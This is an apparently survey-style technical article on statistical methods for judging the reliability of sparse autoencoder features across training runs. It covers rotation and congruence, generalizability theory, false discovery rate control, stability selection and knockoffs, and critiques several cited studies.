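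Raising the cutoff wouldn't be enough either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audits two small SAEs with 128 features each. In the better one, two decoder directions matched the features they should have recovered at cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, yet neither latent fired on any of 500 samples containing its feature. Reporting the share of features above 0.7 and the share above 0.95, along with the correlation of their activations, would be more informative than using any single cutoff.

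### Rotation

Tucker's coefficient can also be low for two factor analyses that agree completely. For any rotation matrix $R$,

$$\Lambda\xi=(\Lambda R)(R^{\top}\xi),$$

so rotated loadings with counter-rotated scores predict exactly the same answers. Infinitely many sets of factors fit equally well. Here are two of them for a school test:

| Question type | Verbal | Mathematical | General | Contrast |
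|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

One analyst reports separate verbal and mathematical abilities. Another reports a general ability and a tendency to be better with words than with numbers. Both pairs of factors predict a correlation of 0.64 between vocabulary and reading, and of zero between vocabulary and algebra. The second pair is the first rotated by 45 degrees in the same plane, so every cosine between a factor in one pair and a factor in the other has an absolute value of 0.71. No factors match at a cutoff of 0.85, and the general factor matches both the verbal and the mathematical one at 0.7, so neither cutoff gives a useful match.

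Psychologists choose among the rotations by preferring loadings where each question depends mainly on one factor. SAE training instead favors sparse activations. If the four directions in the table are scaled to length 1, the verbal feature alone can reconstruct a purely verbal token of strength 1, at a penalty of 1. The dictionary with the general and contrast features needs 0.71 of each, at a penalty of 1.41. That dictionary can't reconstruct a purely mathematical token exactly, because doing so would require a negative amount of the contrast feature, and SAE activations can't be negative.

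The preference reverses if verbal and mathematical content always occur together in equal amounts, because the sparsity penalty is then 1.41 for one general feature and 2 for the two specific features. Sparsity therefore selects the specific features only if they often fire separately. When features fire together, runs with different seeds are more able to learn different features within the same recurring subspace.

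Before comparing two factor solutions, analysts usually rotate one toward the other. Orthogonal Procrustes rotation finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimizes $\lVert A-BR\rVert^2$, where $A$ and $B$ hold the two sets of loadings. If $B^{\top}A$ has the singular value decomposition $USV^{\top}$, then $R=UV^{\top}$. In the example, this rotation turns the general and contrast factors back into the verbal and mathematical ones, with a congruence of 1.

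Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied this to the internal features of an image classifier, ResNet-18. They trained the network from three seeds and correlated each dimension of its second-to-last layer between seeds, across images. The average correlation was 0.003. After they fitted a rotation on half of the test images, the correlation on the other half was 0.813. Distances between images, which no rotation can change, had a correlation of 0.823 without alignment. The three networks had learned much the same arrangement of images in different coordinates.

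Two SAEs trained on the same network already share coordinates, so there is no reason to rotate a whole dictionary. It makes more sense to rotate within a small group of features that seem to span the same subspace. Even then, any two sets of perpendicular directions in a plane match perfectly after rotation, so a high score shows only that the plane recurs.

Rotation also raises the agreement expected by chance, so *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) compares its results with pairs of random vectors rotated toward each other in the same way. Its best text-embedding model reached congruences of 0.88 and 0.82 with two dimensions of human values, significantly higher than those of the random pairs.

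### Whether features keep the same company

Exploratory graph analysis looks for groups of questions instead of estimating loadings. The researcher draws each question as a point and links pairs by their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other questions. A penalty sets the weak links to zero, and an algorithm divides the graph into densely linked communities. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for building questionnaires, presents the method as a complement to or substitute for parallel analysis and factor analysis.

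The bootstrap version repeats the procedure on perhaps 500 resampled datasets. An item's stability is the share of repeats in which it lands in its original community, and items that score below about 0.65 to 0.75 count as unstable. A community's structural consistency is the share of repeats in which it reappears with exactly the same items. In data from a questionnaire on autistic traits, the first analysis found four communities, but only 70% of the repeats did, and the rest found three. Judging by the item scores, the instability came from seven questions about ease in company, which repeatedly landed in two other communities.

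In a neural network, SAE features would take the place of questions, and communities would be sets of features that fire together. If a feature for statutes joined the other legal features in 430 of 500 repeats, its stability would be 0.86, regardless of its decoder direction in another SAE. The resampling should draw whole documents, since tokens from one document are not independent. This method would be useful for checking the lobes that Yuxiao Li, Max Tegmark and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B, because it scores each feature's membership separately.

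The method doesn't scale to a full dictionary. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, and two features that each fire on one token in 100,000 will rarely fire together even in a large sample. Applying the method to a few hundred common features is more realistic. Structural consistency also becomes too strict for large groups. If each member stays in the group in 98% of repeats, independently of the others, a group of seven reappears intact 87% of the time and a group of 50 only 36% of the time.

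Groups built from stable factors can still be unstable. Baek and colleagues found six factors, four of which recurred in a second collection of prompts with a congruence of at least 0.97. But when they sorted the prompts into six groups by their factor scores, the groupings from different bootstrap samples had an average adjusted Rand index of only 0.55.

### How many runs are enough

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that reflects real differences between the things measured. If one run has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $K$ independent runs has

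$$\rho_K=\frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1},$$

the Spearman–Brown formula. With a reliability of 0.5 from one run, four runs give $4\times0.5/(1+3\times0.5)=0.8$. Reaching 0.9 takes nine runs. If one run has a reliability of only 0.2, it takes 16 runs to reach 0.8.

The formula treats all error alike, but a researcher who can afford four SAEs has to decide what to vary. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the error by source. Suppose the scores measure how much deleting each feature worsens the model's predictions, and every seed trains on every data sample. The variance then has four parts that affect the ranking of features: lasting differences between features ($\sigma^2_f$), differences that depend on the seed ($\sigma^2_{fs}$), differences that depend on the data sample ($\sigma^2_{fd}$), and differences specific to one combination of seed and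 sample, together with any noise ($\sigma^2_{fsd}$). With $n_s$ seeds and $n_d$ samples, the reliability of the average score is

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_f}{\sigma^2_f+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{fs}}{n_s}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{fd}}{n_d}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{fsd}}{n_s n_d}} .$$

Take invented values of 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.25, so that one run has a reliability of 0.5. Four runs can then give four different answers:

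| Four SAEs | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One seed, four data samples | 0.65 |
| Two seeds, each on the same two samples | 0.73 |
| Four seeds, one data sample | 0.75 |
| Four seeds, each with its own sample | 0.80 |

Only the last arrangement reaches the Spearman–Brown figure, because it redraws everything in every run. But it can't be used to estimate the separate parts, because seed and sample always change together. Estimating them takes a pilot study that pairs every seed with every sample. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) studies game-playing agents, but its design would serve as a template. It crosses 30 training seeds with a set of maps and repeats each evaluation, which separates the seed-by-map interaction from noise.

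Some choices shouldn't count as sources of error. Li and Ni average over a setting only if the reported result doesn't specify it and its values are interchangeable. By that rule, seeds can be averaged over, but a claim about "layer 12 with 16,384 features" specifies the layer and dictionary size, so results for other layers and sizes belong in separate analyses.

An SAE feature may be missing from some runs, a complication that questionnaires don't have. Leaving those runs out makes the scores look more reliable than they are. If the score measures the effect of deleting the feature, those runs can be scored zero, because a missing feature contributes nothing.

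Small pilots also give unstable reliability estimates, which distort other results when researchers use them to correct for noise. Noise shrinks correlations, and the textbook correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Li and Ni applied this correction to two measures of how difficult training images are, with two seeds per measure. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a real correlation.

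### Reliability studies of internal features

Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to a network's internal vectors in *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?* They knew of no earlier study that had done this. They ran DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, on sonar images of 12,686 patches of seabed, each of which a survey vessel had passed at least twice. Differences between patches accounted for only 21% of the variance in the vectors. Consistent effects of the sonar's bearing and range accounted for another 7%, and the remaining 72% was specific to a single view of a single patch. The reliability was 0.21, and correcting for bearing and range raised it only to 0.22.

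Ordinary stability checks did not detect this. Horsley and colleagues got almost identical clusterings when they reran k-means with new seeds, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.996, but the index fell to 0.08 when they used a different view of the same patches.

A single direction was much more reliable than the full vector. Scores from a probe for coral had a reliability of 0.60, compared with a median of 0.18 for random directions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, three views would bring the probe's reliability above 0.8, while the full vector would need about 16. Part of the probe's advantage comes from the large difference between reef and bare seabed. Among reef patches alone, its reliability was 0.30.

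For SAE features, the closest study, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), examines the scores researchers use to judge how interpretable a feature is. To produce these scores, one language model writes an explanation of the feature from example texts, and another tests how well the explanation predicts when the feature fires. The study held the features fixed and varied the rest of this process. Rewording the explanations had little effect on most scores, but drawing new example texts from the same collection changed almost all of them. On Pythia-160M, the reliability across draws was 0.35 for the best of four scoring methods and 0.18 for the second best. At 0.18, a researcher would have to average about 19 draws to reach a reliability of 0.8. The other two methods had reliabilities slightly below zero, so there is no evidence that averaging would help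 them.

The average over all features hardly changed, so the problem is easy to overlook. But for three of the four methods, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another only about as much as random picks would. Anyone who selects features by such a score and then tests whether they recur across seeds is starting from a nearly arbitrary list.

### Measurement invariance across model sizes

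Comparing two groups of people requires that a questionnaire work the same way in both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal condition, which William Meredith stated in 1993. For an answer $x$, a factor score $\xi$ and a group $g$,

$$P(x\mid\xi,g)=P(x\mid\xi).$$

Two people with the same factor score should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers test this by requiring more of the factor model to be equal across groups at each step and checking how much worse the model fits.

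The dimensions of a small and a large language model don't correspond, so the translation needs something both models share. One possibility is to show both models the same texts and compare several matched features, for example features for insults, threats and shouting that all respond to anger:

| Level | What is equal across groups | Meaning for two model sizes | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
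| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The same features respond to anger | Saying that both models have the factor |
| Metric | Loadings too | Added anger raises each feature equally | Comparing relationships |
| Scalar | Intercepts too | Each feature has the same level on calm text | Comparing averages |
| Strict | Unexplained variance too | Each feature is equally noisy | Comparing the spread of raw scores |

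*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which measures support for military AI in nine countries, gives an example of such a sequence failing at the scalar level. Model fit was measured with an index that equals 1 for a perfect fit. With a single factor, the index was 0.982 at the configural level and 0.980 at the metric level, a negligible drop. At the scalar level it fell by 0.015, more than the usual allowance of 0.01. The answers depended on the attitude in the same way in every country, but their baselines differed, so the countries' averages are not comparable under that model.

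Metric invariance can't be tested on one feature, because activations have no fixed unit. If the larger model's feature responds 1.5 times as strongly, dividing by 1.5 removes the difference. With three features, the test is whether the same divisor works for all of them. It does if all three ratios are 1.5, but not if they are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.4.

Scalar invariance matters most when tracking a feature across models. Suppose a feature's activation is $2a$ in a small model and $2a+1$ in a large one, where $a$ is the amount of anger in the text. On the same texts, with an average $a$ of 1, the average activations are 2 and 3. The 50% increase comes entirely from the higher baseline, not from a stronger response to anger. Baselines are especially fragile in TopK SAEs, because changing $k$ or the dictionary size can shift them.

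No published study seems to have run these tests on internal features. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that applies psychometrics to what models write. The 0.01 allowance comes from survey research and would need recalibrating for activations that are mostly zero.

If invariance failed between two model sizes, the result would be hard to interpret without knowing how often it fails between models of the same size that differ only in their training seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most developers don't release models that differ only in seed. It recommends the Pythia and OLMo 2 families for studying generalization with the models now available.

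## Controlling the share of false discoveries among selected features

To find the features behind a behavior, researchers often test every feature in a dictionary for an association with a label, such as whether a film review is positive. The SAE in Enkhbayar (2025), *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, has 32,768 features. If none of them were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass a test at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction would remove nearly all such false positives, but also many weak, real associations. Controlling the FDR instead keeps more of the real ones.

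### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank $k$ a cutoff of $kq/m$, where $q$ is the target FDR. It then finds the last p-value that is at or below its cutoff and reports every feature up to that rank. Here are ten invented p-values with a target of 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Cutoff |
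|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 |

The last p-value to meet its cutoff is at rank 5, so the procedure selects the first five features, including the one at rank 4 that misses its own cutoff. Bonferroni would select one feature, and uncorrected tests would select six. The cutoff at rank 5 is 0.025, and ten unrelated features would produce about 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 p-values below it, which is 5% of the five features selected.

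The cutoff becomes more lenient as more features pass. If 200 of 32,768 features pass, the cutoff is 0.0003, compared with 0.0000015 for Bonferroni. The p-values can come from any valid test, including the comparison with random networks that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. However, getting a p-value as low as 0.0003 from that comparison would take more than 3,000 random networks.

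The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. SAE features that fire on similar texts have correlated p-values. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) states that the FDR usually stays below its target in such cases, but the share of false findings can vary widely between analyses. With an FDR of 5%, for example, nine analyses out of ten could have no false findings, while half the findings in the tenth are false.

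Getting valid p-values can be harder than correcting them for multiple testing. Testing each feature separately also selects features that are merely correlated with a relevant one. If negative reviews often complain about a film's length, a feature for running times will pass a test for association with sentiment, even if it adds no information beyond a feature for complaints. Fitting all the features in one regression avoids this, but the usual p-values are wrong when there are many features relative to the number of texts. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 200 variables and 500 observations. A variable with no effect had a p-value below 0.05 about 17% of the time, and below 0.001 about 2% of the time. Results were nearly the same with 2,000 variables and 5,000 observations, so collecting more data doesn't help if the number of variables grows in proportion.

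### Stability selection

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) describes a method that doesn't use p-values. It works with any feature-selection procedure, such as the Lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The researcher runs the procedure on about 100 random halves of the data and keeps the features that are selected in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs.

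They tested this on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with activity levels for 4,088 genes. They shuffled all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could be related to vitamin production. An ordinary Lasso, with its penalty set by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often the Lasso selected them, the top four were all unshuffled. When they varied the penalty at random for each gene, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

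The method also comes with a bound on the expected number of false selections, $V$. If the procedure selects $q$ of $p$ features on average,

$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

For a dictionary of 16,384 features, with $q=512$ and $\pi=0.9$, the bound is $262{,}144/(0.8\times16{,}384)=20$.

The bound is easiest to understand when the halves come in pairs, with no overlap between the two halves of a pair. If an irrelevant feature is no more likely to be selected than the average feature, each half selects it with probability at most 512/16,384, or 1 in 32, and both halves of a pair select it with probability at most 1 in 1,024. A feature that 90% of the halves select must be selected by both halves in at least 80% of the pairs, since each half that doesn't select it affects only one pair. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most 1/1,024 divided by 0.8, or about 1 in 819.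 Across 16,384 features, the expected number of irrelevant features selected this often is therefore at most 20.

The bound limits the number of false selections, not their share. Twenty false features may be acceptable in a list of 400 but would be half of a list of 40. Reducing the bound to one means selecting only 114 features from each half, so at most 126 can reach the 90% threshold. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making $q$ large enough to include every relevant feature, so a broad concept may require accepting a higher bound.

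Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the selection procedure does no worse than random guessing, which is a mild assumption. They also assume that irrelevant features are exchangeable, which implies that each is equally likely to be selected. SAE features probably violate this second assumption, because a feature that fires on half of all texts and one that fires on a handful have different chances of being selected by accident. The bound also requires independent observations, so the data should be split into halves by document, not by token.

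Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove the exchangeability assumption by drawing the halves in non-overlapping pairs. Their bound holds even with a single pair. In exchange, it counts features with a low chance of selection instead of irrelevant ones. In the example, it limits how many features with a chance below 1 in 32 end up on the list. The limit is again 20, but it falls if the share of pairs in which both halves select a feature has a single-peaked distribution. With 50 pairs, the limit becomes

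$$\frac{4(1-0.9+0.01)}{1+0.02}\times\frac{512}{16{,}384}\times512\approx6.9 .$$

A stronger assumption about the distribution's shape lowers it further. Shah and Samworth checked that version in several hundred simulated settings and found no significant violations.

Stability selection removes features that were selected only because of chance in sampling, but not misleading features that come from a flaw in the whole dataset. For example, if the positive reviews in a dataset are longer than the negative ones, the method will select a feature for long texts in nearly every half of the data.

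*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses an informal version with a 128-feature SAE, inspecting features selected in at least 40 of 100 simulations. On one dataset, every selected feature met that cutoff, so the paper raised it to 95, which left 25 features. It is encouraging that these covered all five topics in the data. However, the original cutoff has no error bound, because it corresponds to $\pi = 0.4$ and the formula only works for $\pi$ above one half.

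### When correlated features split the vote

Stability selection can miss a real association when several features share it. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) gives the example of two genes in a breast cancer dataset with a correlation of 0.974. Both are strongly associated with how the disease progresses, but a selection procedure needs only one of them. If it selects one gene in half of the subsamples and the other gene in the rest, each has a selection frequency of 0.5 and neither passes the threshold. The same would happen to two SAE features that fire on nearly the same reviews. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that features that fire together can be partly interchangeable, as in the subspaces that recur across seeds.

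One remedy, used in *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022), is to group similar features and count a group as selected whenever any of its members is. This depends on having the right groups, and grouping by similarity can miss the overlap when a feature is a combination of several others but doesn't closely resemble any of them.

Feature Subspace Stability Selection, the method of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't need groups. It treats each feature as a vector with one entry per text. A feature's score is the share of its variance that the selected features explain, averaged over the half-samples. Each of the two genes scores 1 when it is selected and $0.974^2=0.95$ when only the other is, so both average about 0.97.

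A set of features gets the score of its worst-supported direction. For the two genes together, that direction is the difference between them, which neither gene alone explains well. The score is only $(1-0.974)/2=0.013$, so the final list can include either gene but not both. The method adds features one at a time while the set's score stays above a threshold, and it returns several alternative lists when features are interchangeable.

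In a simulation with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection kept no features and had a prediction error of 17.38. The cluster version kept eight features, with an error of 9.20, and the subspace version kept 12, with an error of 0.32. The subspace version had less of an advantage in a second simulation with 200 features, where it had 0.90 false positives, compared with 0.91 for the cluster version and 4.52 for the Lasso. These counts give partial credit for substitutes, so selecting a feature that has a correlation of 0.974 with the right one counts as only 0.05 of a false positive. This makes sense for prediction but less so for an audit that has to name the feature a network uses. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) instead aims to exclude irrelevant features that are correlated with relevant ones, by adding random noise to the features before each fit.

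No one seems to have applied the subspace method to SAEs, but it would be useful for comparing seeds. Features from two dictionaries are vectors over the same texts, so a researcher could measure how well the features selected from one dictionary explain a feature in the other, without matching them one to one. The score expected by chance depends on the number of features. Over 4,096 texts, 512 random vectors explain on average 12.5% of the variance of another random vector.

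### Model-X knockoffs

Knockoffs give every feature a fake copy to compete with. Shuffling a feature's activations across texts would produce a copy unrelated to the label, but it would also remove the feature's correlations with other features. An irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one could then easily beat its copy. Knockoffs keep those correlations. In the version that Candès and colleagues developed, a feature is null if it adds no information about the label once all the other features are known. The procedure has five steps:

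1. Generate a copy of every feature without using the labels. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the originals and copies together, such as a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty.
3. Subtract the size of each copy's coefficient from the size of the original's, $W_j=|b_j|-|\tilde b_j|$.
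4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q .$$

5. Report the features with $W_j\ge t$.

A null feature and its copy are interchangeable, so its $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many null features are at or above $t$. The procedure adds 1 to this number and divides by the number of features at or above $t$ to estimate the share of false discoveries. Suppose 25 features score at least 0.2 and three score −0.2 or less. The estimate is (3 + 1)/25, or 0.16, which is too high for a target of 10%. If 20 features score at least 0.3 and one scores −0.3 or less, the estimate is (1 + 1)/20, or 0.10, and the procedure reports those 20. Because of the added 1, the procedure reports either at least ten features at this target or none.

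The FDR guarantee holds for any relationship between features and label and for any sample size. In a genetic study of Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the same data. However, the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the features, which Candès and colleagues consider realistic when unlabeled data are plentiful. Activations are plentiful because a researcher can run the network on as much text as needed, but describing how thousands of sparse features vary together is still difficult. A common shortcut is to match only their means and covariances, which is exact if the features are Gaussian.

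### The SAE knockoff study

Enkhbayar applied this shortcut to layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative, and tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation to keep the covariance estimate stable. At a target FDR of 10%, 129 features passed. $W_j$ was positive for 332 of the 512 features, whereas random signs would give about 256. If the copies are valid, this is good evidence that many of the features are associated with sentiment.

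Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features are genuine and 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 75% doesn't follow, because a genuine feature can fail a weak test. The covariance between a feature and its copy is the feature's variance minus an amount $s$, and a small $s$ makes the two hard to tell apart. Enkhbayar used the same $s$ for every feature, which limits $s$ to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Candès and colleagues warn that this eigenvalue tends to be extremely small when there are many features, leaving the test with very little power. The 25% is also uncertain, because a 10% FDR is an average over repeated studies, not a limit on the errors in one list of 129 features.

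The study also reports that the average $W_j$ of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of $W_j$ among the rejected ones, and describes a ratio of 2 to 3 as the usual standard for a meaningful difference. But the features were selected for their high $W_j$, so this comparison is another case of double dipping. Taking the top quarter of a list of random Gaussian numbers gives a ratio of about 2. The gap between the group averages is 1.79 standard deviations in the study and about 2.7 for the random numbers.

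Whether the 10% target holds depends on the Gaussian copies. One of the highest-scoring features is exactly zero on about 95% of the sentences. The copies contain continuous noise, so they are almost never zero and are often negative, which a real SAE activation can't be. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian stand-in in the abstract but says in the introduction that the method doesn't assume normality.

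This mismatch can produce false discoveries. Suppose the label depends only on whether feature A fires, and feature B fires at a nearly constant strength whenever A does. B is null, because A already determines the label. But a linear model can't turn A's varying strength into a yes-or-no signal, so it gives B a large coefficient. A valid copy of B would show the same on-off pattern and get a larger coefficient than B half the time. The Gaussian copy blurs the pattern, so B usually gets the larger coefficient. To find out how often such errors occur, a researcher could keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from a few chosen features, run the whole procedure and count the false discoveries.

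The 77.4% accuracy was measured on the same sentences that trained the classifier. The study says in one place that this classifier uses only the selected features, and in another that it uses all 512 features and their copies. The difference matters because a linear model fits even random labels better when it has more inputs. An unpenalized least-squares fit to 4,096 random labels would get about 57% right with 129 inputs and about 72% with 1,024. The penalty in Enkhbayar's regression would lower these figures, but only a test on new sentences would show how well the features predict the labels.

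The results come from one dictionary and one random seed. Another seed would generate different copies and could select different features. Repeating the run with more seeds would show whether it does and take little compute, but testing whether the 129 features recur in another dictionary would require training that dictionary. Because the test includes only 512 features, it measures whether a feature adds information given the other 511, rather than given the full dictionary. A feature may pass only because it stands in for one of the 32,256 features left out.

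Knockoffs test whether a feature is associated with a label, so even a perfect knockoff test would not show that the feature is genuine. A feature for the word "terrible" could pass even though an SAE trained on a random network could also learn it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

No one seems to have replicated the study. The closest published critique is *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), which cites it as an example of error control that leaves the effects of interventions untested. The paper proves that associations observed on ordinary prompts generally can't determine what changing a feature will do. An intervention can push activations in a direction in which they never vary on those prompts, so the prompts contain no information about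 how the network responds to that change.

Guo and colleagues also give an example from Gemma-2-9B with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A feature-importance test with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction selected 39 features for this type of task. Deleting the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the pattern was similar across four model-SAE pairs. Where deleting a feature had an effect, predictions based on association got the direction of the effect right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the network's gradients.

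## How often sparse autoencoder features recur across random seeds

Enkhbayar's 129 sentiment features came from a single dictionary. Several groups have measured how often SAE features recur across seeds, which affects how many of the 129 a second dictionary would contain.

### From agreement to disagreement

An early study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different seeds learned similar features. It shows the distribution of each feature's highest cosine similarity with the other dictionary but doesn't give the percentage of features that recur.

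The agreement between seeds depended on the training objective. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve the model's next-token predictions when the SAE's output replaces the activation, without penalizing reconstruction error. These SAEs needed fewer active features to preserve the predictions equally well, but different seeds produced quite different features. Adding a penalty for changes to the activations in later layers restored the agreement. Apparently, many different dictionaries can preserve the model's output, so choosing features for their effect on the output doesn't make them recur across seeds.

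Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement in TopK SAEs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. Only 42% of the features were shared under their strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder to match a feature to the same feature in the other SAE. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from larger SAEs, with 131,000 features.

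Paulo and Belrose suggest that earlier GPT-2 studies found more agreement partly because those studies used smaller SAEs. That doesn't fit the SAEs of Braun and colleagues, which started with 46,080 features and kept about 26,000 active, compared with about 27,600 features (36 per dimension) in Paulo and Belrose's GPT-2 SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also point to the earlier studies' use of ReLU instead of TopK. This explanation has better support, because ReLU SAEs also overlapped more in their own GPT-2 comparison.

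Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have had no match. Some features must therefore be far more likely to recur than others. The number of unmatched features fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. This suggests that some features might never have a counterpart, however many runs are added, but nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

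Many of the unmatched features are interpretable. A language model's explanations predicted with an average accuracy of 0.72 which texts activate a feature, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One feature for definite articles in legal language scored 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, at a cosine similarity of 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a feature can have a good explanation and still not recur.

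### The distribution of reappearance probabilities

To measure how unevenly features recur, Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 GPT-2 SAEs to estimate each feature's probability of reappearing in another run. When the seeds are independent, the number of other runs with a match for a given feature follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 95 tosses of a biased coin.

The SAEs had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and were trained on a billion tokens. The average reappearance probability was 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The remaining 38% must average a little over 0.6 to produce the overall average. These shares are less exact than you would expect from the number of runs, because a separate comparison of layers reports 45% stable and 8% unstable for what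 looks like the same setting. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The type of SAE matters a great deal:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
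| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens rather than to each token, gave nearly the same results as TopK.

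Among the TopK SAEs, those that reconstructed activations better had more unstable features. But a JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features reconstructed activations as well as a TopK SAE with 80, and had a third as many unstable features. A ReLU SAE with 91 active features also had more stable features than a TopK SAE with 32, at about the same explained variance, but the additional active features make each token harder to interpret.

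Longer training didn't eliminate the unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training in the main TopK setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then leveled off near 8%. It fell by less than two percentage points between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. The stable share kept growing, but at a decreasing rate.

### What stable and unstable features do

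Missing the unstable features matters little if they hardly affect the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features worsened the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but the larger number removed more than offset this, so the unstable set fired about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing the stable features also reduced explained variance more, so they account for most of the SAE's contribution to both reconstruction and prediction.

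However, these are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could control a rare behavior without showing up in this experiment. For example, if a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and deleting it raises the prediction loss on that token by 5, which is a huge increase, the average loss rises by only 0.00005.

Explanations of unstable features often mention spelling, such as words that start with "wr", while those of stable features more often describe phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Given 100 labeled explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones into the two groups with 88% accuracy. Spelling features may still reflect something in GPT-2, since the unstable features together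 span subspaces that recur across seeds.

### The case for consistency as a standard measure

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing from their own experiments that high agreement between runs is achievable. They also argue that researchers should report this agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their TopK SAEs reached a mean matched correlation of 0.82 on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536.

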